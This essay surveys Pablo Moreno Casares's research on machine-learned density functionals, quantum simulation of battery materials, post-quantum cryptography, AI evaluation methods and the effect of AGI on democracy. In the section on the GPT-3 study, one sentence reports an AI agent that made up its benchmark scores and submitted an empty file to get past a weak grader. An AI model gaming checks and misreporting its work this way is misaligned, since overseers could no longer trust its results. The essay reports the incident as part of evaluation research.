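Each e is a known formula for the energy at point r. The simplest is proportional to the density raised to the power 4/3. The network takes the density at that point, how steeply it changes, and a measure of the electrons' kinetic energy, and returns the weights c. To train it, the program predicts a molecule's total energy and squares the difference from the known value. It then calculates how a small change to each network parameter would affect that error, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

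A DFT calculation normally uses the electron density to determine the forces on the electrons, which determine a new density, and repeats this loop until nothing changes. With the trained network, the loop usually converged, but often to a less accurate energy than the network gave from a single evaluation of a good density. The team tried several remedies without success. For the experiments, they took densities from an established functional and used the network only to calculate the energy, so the errors they report are for an easier task than a complete DFT calculation.

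On single atoms, the average error was 0.006 hartree for elements used in training and more than ten times that for other elements. Both exceed the 0.0016 hartree that chemists usually aim for. The team also compiled a dataset of 218 two-atom molecules, 107 of which contain a transition metal such as iron or manganese, usually a difficult case for DFT. When they trained the network on molecules without transition metals, the average error was 0.117 hartree on the training molecules and 1.355 on the rest. Training on molecules with transition metals gave errors of 0.058 and 0.553, respectively. It is encouraging that the network fit the supposedly difficult metals more closely. But 0.553 hartree is about 15 electronvolts, more than it takes to pull apart any two-atom molecule, so this network could not be used to predict chemistry.

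Casares and colleagues presented GradDFT as a tool for building functionals and called these experiments preliminary. In the longer term, they plan to use quantum computers to calculate accurate energies for difficult molecules and to train functionals on those energies. The trained functionals would need little computing power and run on ordinary computers. One of their tests suggests that such accurate data will not be needed for some time. When they added random errors to the training energies, errors below about 0.01 hartree made little difference because the network's own errors were already that large, so more accurate data would help only if the network also improved.

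### Preparing the initial state

The battery estimates covered a single run of phase estimation and left out the extra computation needed when the starting state is poor. In their thesis, Moreno Casares had called this problem the main bottleneck. Fomichev, Hejazi and colleagues, with Moreno Casares as sixth author, addressed it in *Initial state preparation for quantum chemistry on quantum computers* (2023), which was published in *PRX Quantum* in 2024.

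Any starting state is a combination of states of definite energy, and phase estimation returns one of those energies at random. If the lowest-energy state has a share p₀, the computer finds it about once in every 1/p₀ runs. A small share makes the computation long, and it can also make the answer wrong. Because phase estimation reads out a limited number of digits, each energy produces a spread of readings with long tails. A higher energy can occasionally give a reading below the true minimum, an effect Fomichev and colleagues call leakage. When p₀ is very small, these false low readings can outnumber genuine ones, and taking the lowest reading as the answer will give a false result.

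Chemists usually start from a single Slater determinant, the simplest arrangement of electrons in orbitals. For a cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms, the best single determinant had an overlap of only 0.04 with the reference state. The probability of finding that state is the square of the overlap, 0.0016, so finding it would take about 600 runs. A somewhat more complicated starting state had an overlap of 0.69 and would need about two runs. Loading this starting state takes far less computation than phase estimation.

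To get such a state, the team first runs one of the better approximate methods on an ordinary computer and compresses the result. They load it into the quantum computer and can then refine it with a quick, low-precision round of phase estimation, discarding any run that gives a high energy. This also reduces leakage. Finally, they run the full-precision computation.

Choosing between candidate states is harder, because nobody can calculate a candidate's overlap with an unknown ground state. Fomichev and colleagues instead estimate how each candidate's weight is spread over the range of energies, and prefer the one with the most weight at the low end. For the iron-sulphur cluster, the best of four candidates had the highest average energy, so the average can be misleading.

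A quantum computer is also useful if it finds any energy lower than the best ordinary estimate, even if it misses the true minimum. If 5% of the starting state's weight lies below that estimate, twenty runs have a 64% chance of beating it at least once. Fomichev and colleagues look for "Goldilocks" problems, where ordinary methods are good enough to supply a starting state but not the answer. They think molecules with several transition metal atoms are likely candidates, but they did not establish that a quantum computer would outperform an ordinary one on any of them. The iron-sulphur example is good evidence that a better starting state saves runs, but it provides little evidence about quantum advantage because an ordinary computer produced the reference state.

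### What a simulation costs now

More recent papers have greatly reduced the estimates, partly by tackling different problems. Fomichev, Casares and colleagues (2025), in *Fast simulations of X-ray absorption spectroscopy for battery materials*, returned to lithium-excess cathodes, with Moreno Casares as joint first author. They simulate how a small cluster of atoms in the crystal absorbs X-rays, rather than calculating which phase of the crystal has the lowest energy. Experimenters can compare the simulated spectrum with a measured one to work out the charge state of the metal and oxygen atoms, which helps narrow down why the cathode degrades.

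A spectrum can be computed less precisely than a ground-state energy because experiments often blur its features by about an electronvolt. The algorithm simulates how the excited cluster evolves over different lengths of time and measures the result, and an ordinary computer turns the measurements into a spectrum. Fomichev and colleagues reduced the number of gates by rewriting the interactions between electrons in a more compact form. They also limited only the errors that shift the energies, which allowed far fewer time steps, and took fewer measurements at long times, where the signal matters less. For a cluster of lithium, manganese and oxygen, with 22 electrons in 18 orbitals, the longest circuit needs 100 logical qubits and 3.54 × 10⁸ Toffoli gates. They estimate that running the many circuits needed for a full spectrum would take under two days on a machine with 350 logical qubits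 and a megahertz clock.

Moreno Casares lists two other quantum papers from 2025. *Simulating near-infrared spectroscopy on a quantum computer for enhanced chemical detection* (2025) is about how molecules vibrate, and its simulated spectra could help train systems that detect chemicals. Its test case is azidoacetylene, a highly explosive molecule. *Approximating exponentials of commutators by optimized product formulas* (2024), published in a journal in 2025, is more mathematical. It presents new product formulas, which replace a complicated quantum operation with a sequence of simple ones. These formulas reach high accuracy with only two more operations than the theoretical minimum, while earlier recursive constructions needed far more.

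Loaiza, Kunitsa and colleagues (2026) wrote Xanadu's next X-ray paper, *Quantum algorithm for simulating resonant inelastic X-ray scattering in battery materials*, without Moreno Casares as a named author. They simulate a harder experiment, in which the material absorbs one X-ray and emits another. For a manganese-oxygen cluster described with 20 orbitals, one run needs 414 logical qubits and 2.0 × 10¹⁰ Toffoli gates, and a spectrum takes about 2,000 runs.

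| Paper | System | Logical qubits | Costly gates in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues, 2022 | Dilithium iron silicate | 2,375 to 6,652 | Trillions |
| Shokrian Zini and colleagues, 2023 | Three lithium-excess cathodes | 9,808 to 11,130 | 3.87 to 5.00 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli |
| *Simulating near-infrared spectroscopy on a quantum computer for enhanced chemical detection*, 2025 | Azidoacetylene | 173 | 8.47 × 10⁸ T |
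| Fomichev and colleagues, 2025 | Lithium-manganese-oxygen cluster | 100 | 3.54 × 10⁸ Toffoli (longest circuit) |
| Loaiza and colleagues, 2026 | Manganese-oxygen cluster | 414 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ Toffoli |

Only part of the fall from 10¹⁵ gates to 10⁸ comes from better algorithms, because a cluster with 22 active electrons is a much smaller problem than a crystal block with more than 400. But when the X-ray absorption team measured their own optimisations on one fixed cluster, the gate count still fell by five orders of magnitude.

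### Quantum computers and cryptography

Governments pay attention to quantum computing mostly because a large enough machine could break much of the encryption now in use by running Shor's algorithm, which factors big numbers quickly. Moreno Casares has remarked that people in every small field claim it matters for national security, and that quantum computing largely doesn't, as long as people use well-understood cryptographic standards. The US standards agency NIST has published standards meant to resist quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

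NIST published both in August 2024, together with SLH-DSA, a signature standard that relies on hash functions (scrambling functions easy to compute but hard to reverse) instead of lattices. Cryptographers have studied lattice problems for less time than factoring, and SLH-DSA is a backup in case someone breaks ML-DSA.

These standards protect only systems that have adopted them, and NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would not fully ban the older, vulnerable methods until after 2035. Moreno Casares's view therefore holds best for systems that have switched. Until the others do, code-breaking remains a security problem, especially since an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later.

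## AI evaluation and governance alongside the job, 2021 to 2026

Moreno Casares has also worked part-time on AI evaluation, measuring what an AI system can do, how it behaves and where it will fail. This work began during the doctorate, with the 2021 summer internship under José Hernández-Orallo, and most of it since has involved Hernández-Orallo's colleagues in Valencia.

### GPT-3 in ordinary hands

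In 2021 the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued whatever text a person gave it. With a suitable opening text, called a prompt, it could translate a sentence or write a poem. Researchers tended to report results on tasks they had picked, with prompts they had tuned. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022) asked how useful GPT-3 was to people who wrote their own prompts for everyday tasks. The paper came out of the internship, and Moreno Casares was its first author.

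The team compared the cost of doing a task with and without the model. Cost combines the time a person spends with the loss, which runs from 0 for a fully useful answer to 1 for a useless one. Leaving out the weights that put time and loss on one scale, the formulas for n examples of the same task are

cost alone = n × (loss + time to solve)

cost with GPT-3 = time to devise a prompt + n × (loss + time to fill in the prompt, find the answer in the output and check it)

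Suppose devising a prompt takes two minutes, each use takes 40 seconds, and solving an example by hand takes a minute. If the answers are equally good, GPT-3 saves time overall only when there are at least seven examples.

Casares and colleagues recruited 70 volunteers online and randomly divided them into two groups. The 36 people in the first group wrote prompts for four tasks: applying price discounts, emailing a customer about how an investment had turned out, suggesting a recipe for a list of ingredients and utensils, and writing a song about animals for a two-year-old. Each task had an easy, a medium and a difficult version. The researchers ran all 432 prompts through GPT-3, and the same volunteers then picked out the answers and rated their usefulness. The other 34 did the tasks themselves and rated their own answers.

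| Task | Average loss with GPT-3 | Average loss without it | Quicker method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price discounts | 0.61 | 0.31 | Without GPT-3 |
| Email to a customer | 0.59 | 0.38 | Without GPT-3 |
| Recipe | 0.35 | 0.35 | Without GPT-3 |
| Song | 0.47 | 0.47 | No clear difference |

GPT-3 did not outperform the volunteers at anything. Even its recipes, which people found as useful as their own, often called for ingredients that were not on the list. But the time comparison counts all the time spent devising a prompt against a single example, so GPT-3 would have compared better for someone with fifty similar emails to write. The people who worked alone may also have rated themselves generously.

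The team also wanted to know why GPT-3 failed. They divided alignment into three parts: a system must intend to do what the person wants, understand the request, and be competent to carry it out. Misunderstanding can be more dangerous than incompetence, as in their example of someone who asks for the ingredients of a "brownie bomb" and gets instructions for a real bomb.

To separate misunderstanding from lack of skill, the researchers looked at the easiest version of each task, where skill should matter least. GPT-3's average loss on the easiest discount calculations was still 0.71 by a researcher's scoring, which they took as a sign of misunderstanding. This is weak evidence, because a model that can't calculate would fail the easiest sums too. The volunteers also caused some of the failures, since a third of their email prompts left out information that GPT-3 needed.

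They set intent aside, assuming that a language model always "wants" to do the task. That assumption now looks much less plausible. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter to which Hernández-Orallo contributes, reports that an AI agent made up its benchmark scores and submitted an empty file, because its grader checked only whether the scores looked valid.

Casares and colleagues expected their result to change as models improved, and the model they tested is now several generations old. They published the volunteers' prompts so that others could test newer models with them. They also suggested similar studies of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and designed the tasks so that researchers could adapt them for such studies.

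Moreno Casares also worked part-time in communications at FAR.AI for a time, according to their profile there, *Pablo Moreno*. About a year and a half after the internship, a LessWrong reader asked about AI safety research in Spain. Moreno Casares, commenting as PabloAMC, mentioned the FAR.AI job, recommended Hernández-Orallo's group and offered an introduction.

### Predicting which questions a model will get right

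*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a better way to predict which problems an AI model will get wrong and how it will do on tests it has not taken. Readers cannot work out either from a single score, such as the 79.8% that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, achieved on a set of American competition mathematics problems. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

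The preprint lists Moreno Casares fourteenth of 25 authors, with an affiliation at Valencia's AI research institute. A place in the middle of such a long list usually means a supporting role. The university's press release on the news service AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, names five participants from Valencia, but not Moreno Casares.

The method starts with 18 rubrics for scoring how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each rubric's scale runs from 0 to "5+", with three sample questions at every level. In a classic psychology test, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. This question might score 4 for understanding other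 minds and 0 for working with numbers.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing nearly 290,000 scores. Five people scored a sample and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they took the questions at each level of that scale, left out any that demanded a higher level on another scale, and plotted the share the model got right. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results and defined the model's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For one large Llama model from Meta, this was 4.3.

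A model's ability, unlike its average score, should not depend on the mix of questions. The Llama model got 62% of the natural science questions right. If someone repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

Eighteen such numbers make up a model's ability profile, which anyone can compare with the demands of a new question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four scales, in which a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question makes demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the demands on the first, third and fourth scales, but it will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Its surplus on the third scale does not make up for this.

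The curve turns this gap into a probability. If its formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (demand − ability)))

and k is 1.5, say, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%. If developers raised the second ability to 4, it would be 50%.

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. For each language model, it learned from past successes and failures which combinations of demands led to failure. It also used a nineteenth score, for how hard the answer is to guess. The team compared it with a small Llama model they had trained to predict success directly from the text of a question. They measured how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

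| Questions the predictor had not seen | Demand scores, average over 15 models | Trained Llama, average over 15 models | Demand scores, o1 only | Trained Llama, o1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The demand scores help more when the material is unfamiliar, which is when a prediction is most useful. But for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, their advantage on new benchmarks almost disappears. Once GPT-4o has scored the questions, training a predictor on the scores takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a GPU for the Llama predictor.

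In the press release, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, one of the Valencia researchers, said the method predicts with "around 90% accuracy" whether a model will solve a new task. This is less impressive than it sounds, because o1 got 84% of the questions right in the preprint, so always predicting success for it would have been 84% accurate. Always predicting failure for Babbage, an old and weak model, would have been 90% accurate.

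The profiles are probably more useful for explaining results. A civil service exam that supposedly measures logical reasoning also depends considerably on what most of the other scales measure, so a poor score could have many causes. Larger models mostly gained knowledge, while reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, improved at logic and at picking out relevant information. The reasoning models also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

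The battery contains only text and very few questions above level 5. The best models still had a fair chance of success at that level, so their estimated abilities lie beyond most of the data. To fit the curves, the team assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight. Estimates well above 5 therefore depend heavily on it, and measuring stronger models requires harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to subdivide the 5+ level. The scales also measure only what a model is able to do, and the team leaves whether it will deceive a user or cheat on a test to future rubrics.

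### A programme to train evaluators

In 2022 Moreno Casares wanted AI safety to become an academic subject. Before February 2026 they announced a step in that direction, the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which they were helping to set up. People could already learn AI safety through bootcamps, online courses and mentored research, but in the announcement Moreno Casares argued that a maturing field should have academic courses too. People can do great work without a degree, but a credential may help decision-makers judge whom to rely on.

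They also thought that people confused different kinds of evaluation. Evaluation can mean benchmarking, in which a system answers a fixed set of questions, or red-teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. Both have blind spots, so the programme taught several methods and how to combine them. Participants studied online for about 20 hours a week from February to April and did a small project for each module. They then spent a week in Valencia in May, with workshops on evaluating AI for cybersecurity and for risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also carried out original studies in small teams, aiming to produce publishable work.

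Israel Mason-Williams, a doctoral student who took part, writes in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (2026) that the programme chose 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants. The May digest put the group at "30+" as it reached the final week. Speakers came from the UK's AI safety institute, the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind and several research groups, including FAR.AI and Epoch AI, which Jaime Sevilla leads. ValgrAI, a Valencian graduate school and research network, sponsored the programme, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for it. The same funder had approved Moreno Casares's postdoctoral grant in 2022.

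The programme had fifteen applicants for every place. This is good evidence that people want the training, but little evidence of whether AI companies and governments will value the credential. The expectation that they would was the main argument for making it academic. Moreno Casares and the other organisers intended the programme as a pilot for a full master's degree in the following academic year.

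Mason-Williams concluded that evaluators should stop using one-size-fits-all tests, because a good evaluation depends on the question it is meant to answer. This partly conflicts with the general scales, which apply the same 18 rubrics to every task. Unlike a single average score, though, the scales give each task its own profile of demands.

### Other writing in 2026

Moreno Casares also wrote in 2026 about cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and built an interactive model that shows how different assumptions affect its market share. Moreno Casares thinks alternatives to conventional meat are more likely to succeed than campaigns to change people's diets, because the alternatives require less change in behaviour. They also think these alternatives could make factory farming harder to justify.

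Moreno Casares began 2026 with *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order*, which they labelled "fairly speculative". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most economically useful mental work. Moreno Casares argues that democracy and international cooperation both rest on economic dependence, and that AGI could remove it.

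Within a country, rulers and owners have a reason to share power because they need workers, who can refuse to work. If machines can do the work for less, workers lose that leverage. Between countries, trade gives each side a reason to keep to common rules. If AGI makes one country far more productive than the rest, that country has less to gain from trading under common rules and may prefer separate deals on its own terms.

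The usual objection to the international argument is comparative advantage, which lets two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose country A can make 100 machines or 100 tonnes of food a day, and country B can make 1 machine or 10 tonnes of food. To make a tonne of food, A gives up one machine and B gives up a tenth of a machine. If they trade at half a machine per tonne, B can exchange its 10 tonnes for 5 machines instead of making 1. A gives up 5 machines for the food instead of the 10 it would give up by making the food itself, which saves it 5% of a day's output.

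If AGI makes A a hundred times more productive at both, the same trade still saves A 5 machines, but that is now only 0.05% of its output. Trade continues, and B needs it as much as before, but A could stop trading and lose almost nothing. So comparative advantage does not preserve B's bargaining power, and the argument is stronger than the objection suggests.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib pose a more serious challenge to the argument about democracy. They defend markets and democracy as the best institutions even for a future with very advanced AI. They were answering *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper about people slowly losing influence to AI, but much of their reply applies to this argument too.

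Goldstein and Salib expect voters who lose their jobs to demand redistribution. With enough redistribution, people would remain the main customers, and companies would still have to make what people want. Critics reply that a government funded by taxes on AI could ignore its citizens, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib answer that those states own the oil and need few people to extract it. If citizens own the AI systems, the government depends on those citizens for its revenue, and they can withhold it much as workers can strike.

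This depends on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib consider several possibilities, from a single dominant system owned by the government to cheap, widely owned systems. A government-owned AGI would closely resemble state-owned oil, so in that case their reasoning supports Moreno Casares's view.

They also argue that if one company owned all the AI, a majority of voters could tax it heavily or take it over. But this assumes that elections still decide who governs, and Moreno Casares asks why they would once those in power no longer need workers. Goldstein and Salib come closer to this question when they discuss a model in which elites extend the vote because they fear a revolt. They accept that elites would lose this incentive if revolt became impossible. They reply that new technology might give ordinary people powerful weapons, or that AI agents might make demands of their own, though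 neither would be a reassuring basis for democracy.

Broad ownership is the more promising answer because it could replace the leverage that workers lose. But Goldstein and Salib expect it to come partly from redistribution, so voters would probably need to secure it while they still have leverage. Any reform is therefore more urgent than Goldstein and Salib's general confidence in liberal institutions suggests.

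Moreno Casares also considers what "middle powers" such as the EU could do if they do not lead in AGI. They could control bottlenecks in the supply chain, shape technical standards, provide public goods that other countries want, and preserve democracy in more than one place. In a comment about Anthropic and mass surveillance, Moreno Casares noted that the dispute concerned only domestic surveillance, and asked whether the company thought mass surveillance of non-Americans was "just fine".

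Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy for middle powers, made a similar argument about bottlenecks to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. An AI system may design a drug, but somebody still has to test it and build the plant to make it. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this industrial work, which could keep countries at least minimally dependent on each other. That would give A in the example a reason to keep trading, but only until it could build the same factories at home.
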